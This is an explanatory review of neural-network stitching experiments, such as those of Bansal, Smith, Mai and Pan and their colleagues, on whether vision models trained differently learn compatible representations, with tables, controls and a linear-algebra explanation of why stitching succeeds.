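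The researchers joined the early layers of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with each of the three self-supervised methods to the later layers of a ResNet-50 trained on labels. The original networks were about equally accurate, all within a point of 75% except SimCLR at 68.8%. The self-supervised networks' accuracy was measured with a linear classifier on top of the finished representation. The joined networks' error rates were at most about 5 points above the supervised network's. Some of that gap may come from SimCLR's lower accuracy rather than from any incompatibility.

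Joins in the middle of the network are the most informative here. Just before the receiver's final classifier, only a linear calculation remains, so the stitching layer and the classifier together amount to a linear probe on the sender. The self-supervised networks had already done well with a linear probe, so a hybrid joined there would succeed even if the two networks had nothing else in common. A hybrid joined halfway depends on many more of the receiver's layers, which had previously processed only features from a network trained on labels. Its success is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of training lead to similar features.

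### Networks trained on poor labels

Four of the senders were trained with poor labels. One was the network that had learned only to tell animals from objects. For the other three, Bansal and colleagues replaced 10%, 50% or 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Except in the network trained on 100% random labels, roughly the first half of the layers worked as well in a normally trained ResNet-18 as the ResNet-18's own layers. The later layers worked less well.

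A network trained with 50% random labels can still learn what cats look like, which makes the result less surprising. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten classes, a picture of a cat has the label "cat" 55% of the time and each wrong label only 5% of the time.

The animals-or-objects network was not trained to distinguish cats from dogs, but a receiver that had to do so could still succeed using the features from that network's first half. Either those layers learn general features that suit many tasks, as Bansal and colleagues suggest, or they haven't yet discarded the information the receiver needs. Both explanations would lead to a low penalty.

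### Where stitching and CKA disagree

Bansal and colleagues measured CKA on many of the same pairs. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR with one trained on labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, so by this measure the networks were quite different at some layers. Stitching lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, and it worked with either network as the sender.

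Bansal and colleagues take this to mean that the two representations differ only in directions that do not affect the classification, and that CKA counts these differences anyway. Their strongest evidence comes from pairs of networks with the same design and training but different random initializations. CKA for these pairs could fall as low as 0, the lowest possible score, although the networks stitched together well.

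The other reading is that stitching can miss relevant differences. Suppose the SimCLR network represents the background, lighting and angle of view, and the supervised network discards them. When the SimCLR network feeds into the supervised one, the stitching layer can drop the extra features. In the other direction, the later layers of the SimCLR network may still perform well without them. If so, the penalty would be low both ways, even though only the SimCLR network could support a task that involved lighting.

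One detail of the CIFAR-10 experiment favours this second reading. CKA was lower between the SimCLR network and the supervised one than between two supervised networks with different random starts, but the stitching penalties for the two kinds of pair were in the same range. CKA therefore detected a difference due to the training method, beyond the ordinary variation between runs, that stitching did not. The difference may well be irrelevant for choosing between ten classes, as Bansal and colleagues say, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know what the two networks had learned.

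The two readings are compatible. Under either one, the experiments support a claim about the information and format that a particular classifier needs. This claim is weaker than saying that the representations are the same.

### Untrained senders

When Bansal and colleagues used an untrained sender, the penalty was high at the later joins on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A linear stitching layer could not make up for the lack of training, so trained senders must succeed at those depths mostly because of what they learned.

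At the earliest joins, however, the penalty was low even with an untrained sender. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the early layers of a trained network behave much like random ones, and they found the same pattern with CKA.

The size of the first layer may explain part of this. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, the first layer computes 64 numbers from each patch of 3×3 pixels, which contains only 27 numbers because each pixel has three colours. Sixty-four random weighted sums of 27 numbers almost certainly preserve everything in the patch, and a linear map can recombine them into any other weighted sums that the receiver takes as input. The real layer also sets negative results to zero, which makes the recovery approximate, but it has many more sums than the 27 needed. The first layer of ResNet-20 has only 16 channels, so it must lose some of the information in the patch. This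 could be why Csiszárik and colleagues had their worst results there and why wider networks did better.

Csiszárik and colleagues found another sign that early joins have many solutions. They trained several stitching layers for the same pair of ten-layer networks from different random starts, then averaged the weights of the successful ones in pairs. At most depths, the averaged layer worked about as well as the two it came from. In the first three layers it often did not, so training had produced solutions there that were not just small variations on one another.

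Easy stitching of early layers is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned anything in common. The equal scores in the first row of the AlexNet table might have little to do with training, and Lenc and Vedaldi report no untrained sender for comparison. The experiments with poor labels provide stronger evidence because the network trained on entirely random labels acts as a partial control. It had the same design and pictures as the others, but its first half did not fit as well, so the good fit of the animals-or-objects network was not automatic in at least some of those layers.

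A better measure of shared learning at each join is how much lower the penalty is with a trained sender than with an untrained one. The difference is small at the first layers because both senders do well. It is much larger in the middle of the network, where the untrained sender fails and the receiver still has several non-linear layers left to run. The low penalties between separately trained networks best support the Anna Karenina claim at these middle joins.

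### What the pairs had in common

Nearly all of these hybrids joined two networks of the same design, though sometimes of different widths. Bansal and colleagues warn that joining different architectures is tricky and requires a careful choice of stitching layer. They describe joining transformers only to other transformers, although Csiszárik and colleagues credit them with joining a transformer to a residual network. A shared design could explain some of the compatibility, since it fixes the number of steps in the calculation and how much spatial detail remains at each one.

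The tasks were also narrow. Most experiments used tiny images in ten classes, and the sender, receiver and stitching layer were usually all trained on the same dataset. Mai and colleagues went well beyond this with DINOv2 and SigLIP2. The table compares the accuracy (in per cent) of their hybrids with that of the self-stitch controls, which measure how much the stitching layer improves accuracy just by adapting to the satellite images.

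| Network | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with the extra layer | 41.5 | 59.7 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 with the extra layer | 50.5 | 62.0 | 68.9 |
| DINOv2 sender, SigLIP2 receiver | 59.8 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 sender, DINOv2 receiver | 53.8 | 69.6 | 72.2 |

The hybrids beat both controls at all three depths. On pictures of animal species and aircraft, 10 of the 12 hybrids at these depths also did. The control is weak at layer 6, though, because inserting the extra layer made DINOv2 worse. It scored 41.5% with the layer, while a linear classifier on the intact network reached 46.7%. The comparison at layer 22 is more trustworthy, and the advantage there is about 2 points.

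Mai and colleagues also trained stitching layers at layer 22 on 1.1 million general pictures, without labels, by matching the receiver's final features. With a linear classifier on top, these hybrids did about as well on the satellite pictures as hybrids whose stitching layers were trained on satellite pictures. With DINOv2 as the sender, the scores were 53.8% and 54.7% respectively. A map that works on pictures it was not fitted to is better evidence of a general correspondence between two networks than a map trained on the labels of a single task.

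These results show that large networks with quite different training can also be compatible, but they count against a strict version of the Anna Karenina claim. If DINOv2 and SigLIP2 had the same representations, exchanging their layers would give the same accuracy as the controls. Mai and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary strengths, which implies that the networks differ in ways that matter for the task.

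None of these studies joined two weak networks, so weak networks trained the same way might fit together as well as good ones do.

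## Joining a better network to a weaker one

For two equally good networks, the Anna Karenina claim predicts at best a penalty near zero. The more-is-better claim predicts a negative penalty when the sender is better than the receiver.

### More pictures, longer training and wider layers

Bansal and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, using ResNet-18s that differed in one resource at a time. They plotted the gains but did not state their size in the text.

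In the data experiment, the receiver had trained on 10,000 pictures and the senders on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000. The hybrid with the 25,000-picture sender made fewer errors than the intact receiver. The size of the sender's training set made little difference for joins at the first few layers, but for joins in the middle of the network, accuracy fell quickly when the sender had trained on fewer pictures. Bansal and colleagues infer that each layer has its own "sample complexity", the number of examples it needs to work well.

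The paper is inconsistent about how many pictures the receiver was trained on. The number is 10,000 in the main text, but the appendix describes the same plot as if it were 5,000 in one place and the whole dataset of 50,000 in another. The main text is the most explicit of the three descriptions. The reported gain makes sense only with one of the two smaller numbers, because the network trained on 25,000 pictures would be weaker than a receiver trained on all 50,000.

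In the training-time experiment, the receiver had trained for 80 epochs (passes through the training pictures) and the senders for 40, 80 or 160. Longer training gave better senders, and the early layers reached their final quality sooner than the later ones. The description suggests that these networks were snapshots from a single run. If so, the 160-epoch network was the 80-epoch network after 80 more epochs of training, which makes their compatibility less surprising. CKA also rated these two as similar.

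The training schedule may have helped too. The paper's standard recipe lasts 64,000 steps and cuts the learning rate to a fifth at the halfway point. If the 160-epoch run followed this recipe, the 80-epoch receiver had trained only at the highest learning rate, which keeps the weights fluctuating around a good setting. Much of the later training would then have let the same features settle.

The width experiment used networks with 0.25, 1 or 2 times the usual number of channels. Early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but the reverse swap brought no improvement. The difference in channel counts explains some of this asymmetry. In the last blocks, the narrowest network has 128 channels and the widest has 1,024. A linear map from 128 channels to 1,024 can only produce combinations of the original 128, while a map in the other direction can combine all 1,024.

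The stitching layer is also larger relative to the receiving network when that network is narrow. A map from 1,024 channels to 128 has about 131,000 weights, equal to nearly a fifth of the narrowest network's total of about 700,000. For two networks of the usual width, the proportion was 2.3%.

### Why a gain was not guaranteed

The receiver's later layers are frozen, so a better network's features could have been useless to them. For example, a network that relies only on horizontal lines could not use a feature that detects furry ears. Long training could also have changed a network's representations so much that the layers trained for 80 epochs could no longer use them.

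The penalty can therefore be negative only if the sender supplies information that the receiver's own early layers miss, and the receiver's later layers can use it without retraining. In the land surveyor analogy, a draughtsman who has worked only from a junior surveyor's notebooks draws better maps from a senior surveyor's notebooks. Some errors in the old maps must have come from the measurements, and the draughtsman's methods must already have been good enough to draw more accurate maps from better measurements.

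CKA can't detect this, because it is symmetric. It fell as low as 0 between the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 pictures, and ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 between the narrowest and widest networks.

### Layers that need little data

If some layers need few examples, it should be possible to train them on a small dataset and use the full dataset only for the rest. Bansal and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18, training some layers on 5,000 pictures, freezing those layers, and then training the others on all the pictures.

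The main text and the appendix report the experiment differently. In the main text, the first three and last three layers, about half of the network, are frozen, and accuracy is within 2 percentage points of the original network's. In the appendix, layers 0, 1, 8, 9 and 11 are frozen, and the gap is about 3 points. The researchers chose those five layers by stitching a network trained on 5,000 pictures to one trained on the full dataset, in both orders, and picking the layers with a penalty close to zero.

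Either version suggests that extra data mainly improves the middle of the network. The experiment provides less evidence about compatibility than stitching does, because the retrained layers could adapt to the frozen ones around them, whereas in stitching the receiving network is frozen.

### Which network the hybrid has to beat

When a strong and a weak network are joined, either can be the sender, which supplies the early layers, and the hybrid's accuracy can be compared with that of either network alone. "Joining them improved the weak network" could describe two of these four cases, since either network could be the sender when the hybrid is compared with the weak one. Only the case with the strong network as sender tests the more-is-better claim.

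Mai and colleagues provide figures for all four. Besides DINOv2 and SigLIP2, they stitched a 24-layer version of CLIP trained on about 400 million captioned pictures. The table shows accuracy in per cent on satellite pictures for joins at layer 22, with SigLIP2 as the strong network and CLIP as the weak one. "Alone" means the self-stitch control, a single network with the same extra layer.

| Sender | Receiver | Hybrid | Compared with | Difference |
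|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 71.9 | Receiver alone (60.7) | +11.2 |
| Strong | Weak | 71.9 | Sender alone (68.9) | +3.0 |
| Weak | Strong | 62.9 | Receiver alone (68.9) | −6.0 |
| Weak | Strong | 62.9 | Sender alone (60.7) | +2.2 |

The more-is-better claim concerns the top row, where a strong sender improves a weak receiver. In the bottom row, the weak network supplies the early layers and the strong network supplies the later ones. This hybrid also beats the weak network, because the strong network's later layers make better use of the early layers' output. Measured against its receiver, the strong network, it has a penalty of 6 points.

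The pattern at layer 22 was the same when DINOv2 replaced SigLIP2. CLIP alone scored 60.7% and DINOv2 alone scored 69.9%. The hybrid scored 64.0% with CLIP as the sender and 71.9%, higher than either model alone, with CLIP as the receiver. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender discards information the task needs and no receiver can restore it, but that if a strong sender preserves the information, even fairly weak later layers can turn it into good predictions. They compare this to systems that locate objects in pictures, where a better network for the early processing reliably improves the results.

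At layer 22 of 24, though, the hybrid is mostly SigLIP2, the sender, so it should beat CLIP. Its 3-point gain over SigLIP2 is more informative. At layer 6, where three quarters of the layers come from CLIP, the hybrid still scored 59.8%, against 48.5% for CLIP alone.

With the extra layer at layer 14, CLIP scored 63.1%, slightly more than SigLIP2 (62.0%) and DINOv2 (59.7%). As a sender at that depth, it produced hybrids that beat both of the networks they came from. So the weak-sender pattern appears at the later joins, where CLIP did worse than the other two.

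In the same study, Mai and colleagues also trained the stitching layer without labels and concluded that a weaker sender with a stronger receiver works better than the reverse, which seems to conflict with this. DINOv2 is the weaker model in their main pair when each has a linear classifier on top, and hybrids with DINOv2 as the sender were more accurate than those with it as the receiver at all six joins.

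But matching trains a hybrid to imitate its receiver, so a better receiver gives it a better model to copy. The penalty accounts for this by comparing each hybrid with its own receiver. On that measure, the weak sender's advantage disappears with final-feature matching. Hybrids with SigLIP2 as the sender beat their receiver by an average of 0.6 points over the six joins, compared with 0.2 points for the other order. The advantage remained with direct matching at the three earliest joins, where hybrids with SigLIP2 as the sender scored only 27% to 32%, far below their receiver, DINOv2.

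### Why engineers put the small network first

Stitching also has a practical use, for which the preferred order of the networks is the opposite of that in the more-is-better result. In *Stitchable Neural Networks*, Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023) built many networks of intermediate size from a few existing ones, so that a phone or a server could run the most accurate one it had the computing power for. They started with three vision transformers from the DeiT family (tiny, small and base) and made 68 hybrids between neighbouring sizes.

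By default, the smaller network supplied the early layers and the larger network the later ones. Most hybrids were more accurate in this order than in the reverse, which gave erratic results, especially between the small and base networks. According to the researchers, this is because activations passing from a wide network to a narrow one have to fit into fewer dimensions, which loses information and makes training harder. The small-to-large order also matches how networks are usually designed, with later layers wider than earlier ones.

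Most of the hybrids were between the two original networks in accuracy. On ImageNet, the small network scored 79.5% and the base network 81.9% after the joint training. A hybrid with half of its blocks from each scored 81.5% and used 11.2 billion operations per picture, compared with 17.6 billion for the base network. One hybrid, with a quarter of its blocks from the small network, scored 82.0%.

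This preference is weak evidence against the more-is-better claim because Pan and colleagues did not keep the networks frozen. They found that training only the stitching layers worked well for just some of the hybrids, so they retrained all the weights for 50 epochs, with another network's outputs as an additional guide. Their comparison shows which hybrids are easy to train, not which network has the better representation. Still, it suggests that the wide-to-narrow gain on CIFAR-10 may not carry over easily to other networks.

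The small-to-large order does not always serve even its own purpose. In *Stitched ViTs are Flexible Vision Backbones*, a later paper from the same group, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some of these hybrids did worse than the small network alone while needing more computation. They therefore allowed both orders, as well as hybrids that start in one network, pass through the other and return. In *KLAS*, Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) kept the smaller network as the sender and treated the receiver's accuracy as the most a hybrid could achieve, whereas in the more-is-better experiments the hybrid has to beat that accuracy.

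### When both orders beat the baseline

Smith and colleagues argue that a negative penalty does not show that the sender's representation is better. They tested pairs of networks in both directions and found that the hybrid could beat its baseline whichever network was the sender.

In the clearest case, one network had learned to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and the other plain patches of colour. The test pictures were digits on backgrounds whose colour always corresponded to the digit. On these, the digit network alone scored 97.8% and the colour network alone 68.6%. With the colour network as the sender and the digit network as the receiver, the hybrid scored 99.9%, which would imply that the colour network has the better early layers. With the roles reversed, the hybrid scored 98.5%, far above the colour network's 68.6%, which would imply that the digit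 network has the better early layers.

They also stitched the digit network to itself. Accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, even though the sender could not be better than the receiver. Even senders with random weights beat the digit network's baseline. Smith and colleagues conclude that the stitching layer does more than align two representations, and that stitching accuracy is unsuitable for ranking them.

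The swap did not always produce a contradiction. Those scores are for joins near the start of the network. Using the digit network as the sender at the same point lowered the accuracy of a network trained on the matched digits and colours from 99.9% to 98.1%, but the accuracy of a network trained to name the background colour behind random digits stayed at 100%.

The baselines are low because neither the digit network nor the colour network was trained on pictures in which digit and colour matched. The colour network's training pictures contained no digits. The stitching layer was trained on the matched pictures, so it could raise either network's score just by adapting that network to them.

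Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They stitched a digit network of a different design, VGG19, to itself. Accuracy hardly changed when they trained the stitching layer on the kind of pictures the network had been trained on, but it rose when they trained the layer on the matched digits and colours. The experiment used only one network, but it suggests that much of the self-stitching gain comes from the change of pictures.

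The CIFAR-10 experiments left less room for such adaptation, since all the pictures came from one dataset, but they still left some. In their general method, Bansal and colleagues train the stitching layer on the task's training set, so the layer may have been trained on all 50,000 labelled pictures, while the receiver was trained on only 10,000. An improvement over the intact receiver could come partly from the extra labels.

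Comparing different senders joined to the same receiver is more informative than the comparison they emphasise. The receiver trained on 10,000 pictures was also joined to a sender trained on 10,000 pictures, with the same kind of stitching layer and the same chance to adapt. If a sender trained on 25,000 pictures does better at the same join, the stitching layer alone can't explain the difference. The 80-epoch sender is the equivalent baseline in the training-time experiment, and if the snapshots did come from one run, that hybrid is a network stitched to itself. The steady improvement in the hybrids as the sender's training data increases is therefore stronger evidence than the negative penalty.

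### What is left after the self-stitch control

The self-stitch control makes Smith and colleagues' objection measurable, because any gain the extra layer can produce on its own also raises the baseline.

The control accounts for most of the digit network's gain. The colour network's early layers raised the digit network's accuracy by 2.1 points, and the digit network's own early layers raised it by 1.7 points, a difference of 0.4 points.

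Mai and colleagues found that their hybrids of DINOv2 and SigLIP2 were more accurate than the controls on the satellite pictures at layer 22. The hybrids scored 72.2% with SigLIP2 as the sender and 71.8% with DINOv2 as the sender, while the two controls scored 69.9% and 68.9%.

The remaining advantage is small. The better hybrid correctly classified 37 more of the 1,612 test pictures than the better control did. Mai and colleagues published counts of the pictures that only one of the two classified correctly. By those counts, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the two were equally accurate.

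Two of the hybrids scored lower than a control, both on pictures of aircraft. At layer 14, the hybrid with DINOv2 as the sender scored 87.6%, compared with 88.1% for SigLIP2 stitched to itself. At layer 22, the hybrid with SigLIP2 as the sender scored 91.0%, compared with 91.2% for DINOv2 stitched to itself. Each gap is fewer than 20 pictures, so these results are close to ties. On a different task, labelling every pixel of a scene, the hybrids beat both controls at layer 22 by 0.3 and 0.5 points on a standard score for overlap.

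The stitching layer in these tests was a two-layer perceptron, unlike the linear layers of 2021. With a linear layer at layer 22, the hybrid with SigLIP2 as the sender still scored 71.9%. With the order reversed, the score fell to 69.6%, just below the DINOv2 control. The comparison is a little unfair to the linear hybrids because the controls kept the perceptron, and Mai and colleagues do not give self-stitch scores for a linear layer.

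More flexibility did not always give higher accuracy. The most flexible of the three types of stitching layer reused one of the sender's own layers with small trainable adjustments, which let it combine information from different patches of the image. It reached only 65.0% and 67.3% accuracy at the same depth.

### Better versions or different features

Bansal and colleagues describe the better network as having learned better versions of the same features. For example, a receiver that already uses curve detectors would immediately benefit from more accurate ones. But the sender could also detect something that the receiver never learned to detect, and the stitching layer could pass it on in a form that the receiver happens to be able to use.

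Under either explanation, a better sender's success is evidence that the two representations are compatible, but also that they are not the same.

The two explanations make different predictions about swapping the networks. If the strong network has better versions of everything in the weak one, a strong sender should help a weak receiver, and a weak sender should harm a strong receiver. The width experiment fits this pattern, as does CLIP at the later joins. If each network has useful features that the other lacks, the stitched network can outperform both originals in either order, as happened with DINOv2 and SigLIP2. On this view, Smith and colleagues' results for swapped pairs are not strictly contradictory, because each penalty is measured against its own receiver and each network can supply what the other lacks. The swaps do rule out a single ranking of representations from worse to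 better.

The predictions of individual hybrids also suggest that DINOv2 and SigLIP2 have complementary features. At layer 22, exactly one of the two self-stitched controls was right on 313 of the 1,612 satellite pictures. Each hybrid got about 62% of those pictures right, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two controls' answers at random. The hybrids gained little on the other pictures. The hybrid with SigLIP2 as the sender was right on 47 pictures that both controls got wrong, and wrong on 40 that both got right. With DINOv2 as the sender, the counts were 54 and 52.

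Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right answer when the two networks disagreed. Complementary features would produce this result, but the comparison lacks a baseline. Two training runs of the same network would also disagree on some pictures, and a hybrid of them might show part of the same effect.

A gain in only one direction doesn't prove that the features are the same either. The stitching layer in the CIFAR-10 experiments learned from labels, so it could send evidence for "cat" through any receiver channel that led to the right answer, even one that normally responded to something else. This is easiest when the networks are joined at a late layer, where a good sender has already nearly separated the classes.

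Label-free matching removes that route for the stitching layer, and some of the gain remains. Mai and colleagues trained a layer-22 hybrid, with SigLIP2 as the sender, only to imitate DINOv2's final features. A linear classifier on top of the hybrid reached 50.8%, compared with 46.7% on DINOv2 itself. Useful information from SigLIP2 had passed through layers that had never processed it before. We can't tell from the score whether that information was a cleaner version of something DINOv2 already detected or something new to it. To find out, researchers would need networks whose features they know in advance. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, nobody knew what the network trained on 25,000 pictures had learned that the one trained on 10,000 had not.

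## Joining networks known to use different information

Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by building networks whose cues they had chosen in advance. Some classified pictures by colour and others by shape, and the researchers tested whether stitching could distinguish the two kinds. Bansal and colleagues had written that two networks with very different internals "would fail to be stitching connected". If they were right, joining a colour network to a shape network should give a high penalty.

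Smith and colleagues count two networks as different if they rely on different patterns in the input, so a network that identifies birds by shape differs from one that uses plumage, even if both name every bird correctly. This matters because networks often learn shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training pictures but fail elsewhere. Smith and Marcu (2024) had already made the same argument at a workshop, in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*.

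### Coloured digits

The main experiment used pictures from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and four ResNet-18s. Two of the networks came from the swapped-order tests: the digit network, trained on randomly coloured backgrounds, and the colour network, trained on plain patches.

The background network trained on the same kind of picture as the digit network but learned to classify the background colour. The matched network trained on pictures in which each digit had its own background colour, so it could use shape, colour or both.

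Smith and colleagues then used each network as a sender, with the digit network as the receiver, and trained stitching layers on these matched pictures at five joins. Every hybrid was more accurate than the digit network alone, at every join. At the first join, the background, matched and colour networks all gave 99.9% accuracy. A network that had never seen a digit was therefore fully compatible, by the 2021 criterion, with one that had learned to ignore colour.

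The receiver processed the senders' output differently. The researchers counted the independent directions that the activations filled in the receiver's first layer after the join. At two of the five joins, the counts for the digit sender and the matched sender clearly differed, although both hybrids gave nearly the same answers.

A much smaller convolutional network gave less uniform results. The receiver, trained on greyscale digits, had a baseline of 88.2%. With a colour network as the sender, the hybrids scored about 77% at the first two joins, then 98% and 97% at the last two. The low early scores are not evidence of the difference in cues, because hybrids with a matched sender also scored only 79% there. At the last two joins, the hybrids with the matched sender scored only 93%, so by this measure the colour network was the better fit for a receiver that relies on shape.

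Restricting the stitching layer did not help either. Smith and colleagues added a training term that pushes the layer's weights towards zero. With a weak term, hybrids of a colour sender and a digit receiver still scored at least 99.9% at every join. A term ten times stronger lowered accuracy at some joins, but it lowered accuracy even more when they stitched the colour network to itself.

### Removing the digits

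One objection to the coloured-digit test is that shape information may have leaked through the sender. The matched pictures contain digits, and a colour network need not erase the strokes in its early layers, so the stitching layer could have extracted them and passed them on.

To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They joined the colour network to a receiver trained on greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitching layer on plain colour patches. They assigned each colour to one of the receiver's ten answers. The hybrid scored 100% at every join. The receiver alone scored 99.0% on greyscale digits.

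The 1-point gain compares accuracy on two different tasks, and naming ten colours is easier than reading handwriting, so it is not a stitching penalty in the usual sense. The important result is that a receiver trained only on shapes could sort colours perfectly once a stitching layer had adapted its input.

The sender's training contributed nothing to this result. An untrained sender also gave 100% at every join, because random layers keep different colours apart. A linear probe on an untrained ResNet-18 identified the colour of every patch at all six depths tested.

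They next replaced the sender with random numbers. For each of the ten classes, they picked a random point in the space of possible activations and made 6,000 training examples by adding random noise to it. With a stitching layer trained on these clusters, the digit network's accuracy was again above its baseline.

The hybrid was more accurate when the clusters were tighter. Joined before the third block of a receiver that scored 98% on ordinary MNIST digits, it scored 99.7% with a noise radius of 0.5, 97.3% at 0.9 and 96.0% at 1.0. The original points had coordinates between 0 and 1, so a radius of 1.0 was as large as the whole range. By adjusting the noise, Smith and colleagues could make the hybrid score above, level with or below the receiver.

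In another test, they stitched a network to itself but raised every label by one, so the stitching layer had to make the receiver classify a picture of a 7 as an 8. The network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart. Yet at the later joins, the hybrid gave the shifted labels about as accurately as the intact network gave the correct ones. With greyscale digits, accuracy always dropped at the early joins.

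The same method works with networks that produce pictures. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, here 128, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the list. Smith and colleagues stitched an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on MNIST digits. Judging by eye, they found that the hybrid turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits.

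### Photographs and birdsong

Colour patches and digits are easy to separate, so Smith and colleagues repeated the tests with ResNet-50s. One was an ordinary ImageNet network, which tends to rely on texture. Another was trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the photographs in which local texture no longer predicts the label, so the network had to rely more on shape. A third had learned to identify ten bird species from spectrograms, pictures of sound.

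The receiver often has no useful accuracy on the sender's task. The birdsong network, for example, correctly classified only 6.6% of pictures from ten ImageNet classes, less than the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore compared most hybrids' accuracy with the receiver's accuracy on its own task. For the Stylized receiver, they used its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which was higher than its accuracy on its own pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

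| Sender → receiver | Join 1 | Join 2 | Join 3 | Join 4 | Join 5 | Join 6 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |

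The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the birdsong stitch. One passage describes joining the birdsong network to the ImageNet network, which suggests the birdsong network is the sender. But the tables list ImageNet as the sender, and the 78.0% baseline is the birdsong network's accuracy on birdsong, which makes that network the receiver.

The birdsong result is weaker than it first appears because the hybrid beats the baseline only at the last join. There, the hybrid amounts to a linear probe on the ImageNet network, whose features already separate ImageNet classes. At the first three joins, where the hybrid depends on many of the birdsong network's layers, it gets at most 25% right.

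The noise result is harder to dismiss because the receiver still has many non-linear layers to run at the third join, and they correctly sorted 96.6% of the noise samples into 1,000 classes. The first two joins may have failed because Smith and colleagues trained each stitching layer for only 20 epochs with no tuning.

Stitching the Stylized network into the ImageNet network failed at every join. The researchers attributed this to the Stylized network's weakness, because it scores only 56.2% on its own pictures. The hybrid scored 49.2% at the last join, not far below that, and could hardly have reached the ImageNet network's 76.1%, which was measured on easier pictures. The failure therefore does not show that stitching detected a difference between texture and shape.

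### Why a linear map can be enough

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work mainly because the sender's representations form a separate cluster for each class.

Suppose there are $K$ classes. Let $\mu_k$ be the sender's average activations for class $k$, and $\nu_k$ the receiver's own average for the class that should be its answer. Put the averages side by side as the columns of two matrices, $M$ and $N$. If the columns of $M$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then $M^{+}M$ is the identity matrix and the map

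$$W = N M^{+}$$

satisfies $W\mu_k = \nu_k$ for every class. It sends each of the sender's averages exactly to the chosen average in the receiver, whatever the two networks had learned to detect.

For example, suppose a colour network outputs $(2, 1)$ for an average red patch and $(1, 1)$ for an average green one. At the join, a digit network has average activations $(0, 3)$ for the digit 0 and $(4, 1)$ for the digit 1. The map

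$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 8 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns red into 0 and green into 1. Another map,

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

turns red into 1 and green into 0, which is the shifted-label test in miniature. Nothing about redness resembles the shape of a 0. The labels used in training determine which correspondence the layer learns.

Real pictures vary around their class average, and the map can magnify that variation. A slightly unusual red patch at $(2.1, 1)$ maps to $(-0.4, 3.2)$, more than four times as far from its target as it was from the average. The receiver still classifies the patch correctly if this point is closer to the receiver's activations for 0 than to those for 1. The clusters therefore need to be tight compared with the distances between them, which is why looser noise clusters gave lower accuracy.

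Linear independence is easy to satisfy when there are more dimensions than classes. Ten random points in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost certain to be independent. Trained networks also separate the classes more clearly towards their last layers, so stitching at a late layer is almost guaranteed to work well for any accurate sender.

A 1×1 convolution is more constrained than this argument assumes, because it applies the same weights at every position in the grid. To match the averages exactly, one matrix would have to map the sender's average to the receiver's at every position and for every class. In the ResNet-18s used for the digits, the activations before the second block have 64 channels on a 7×7 grid. Ten classes and 49 positions make 490 lists of 64 numbers, which cannot all be linearly independent, so such a matrix may not exist. This constraint disappears at the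 final join, where each picture has only one list of channels.

The same restriction may explain some failures. In VGG19, an early join has 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, about 21 times as many positions. Stitching noise clusters into colour-trained networks at this join gave very uneven results, and repeated attempts with the worst receiving network scored between 40% and 80%. Smith and colleagues suggest that the larger grid may be one cause.

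A 1×1 convolution also can't create the shape of a digit. A plain colour patch produces nearly the same activations at every position, except around the edges, and a 1×1 convolution leaves them nearly uniform, so the greyscale network can't have received anything like a pen stroke from the colour network. It must have given the right answers in response to textures that no handwritten digit would produce. A stitch can therefore succeed without matching the class averages exactly.

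### How much this says about the 2021 experiments

Bansal and colleagues always scored their hybrids on the task that the receiver was trained to do. The tests with colour patches, noise, shifted labels and birdsong drop this restriction, so they show what a stitching layer can do without it. The coloured-digit test is much closer to the original method, because the digit network was trained to name digits and the hybrid had to do the same, although the backgrounds no longer varied at random.

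The coloured-digit test follows the original rules but allows shape information to leak through the sender. The colour-patch test prevents this but changes the receiver's task. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the change and argue that it was necessary to rule out leakage.

The untrained-sender control provides a stronger reply to their argument. On CIFAR-10, untrained senders gave a high penalty at later joins, which indicates that a successful sender must have learned something. On the coloured digits, untrained senders beat the digit network's baseline, though by less than the background, colour and matched networks did. A researcher who ran the control would therefore have seen that a low penalty meant little on this task. Smith and colleagues point out that Bansal and colleagues never required passing the control before using the method, and they see the untrained senders' success as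 further support for the clustering explanation.

Both sides are partly right, because the control addresses only part of the question Smith and colleagues raise. A high penalty for untrained senders shows that the trained sender learned to make the classes usable, but not which cue it relied on. If cars in CIFAR-10 usually appeared on roads, a network that detected roads and one that detected wheels could both pass.

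The hybrid would be just as accurate in that case, so the penalty cannot reveal the difference. Almudévar and Ortega prove more generally that two representations can be equivalent for a task even though each discards different details of the input.

### When a sender really lacks the information

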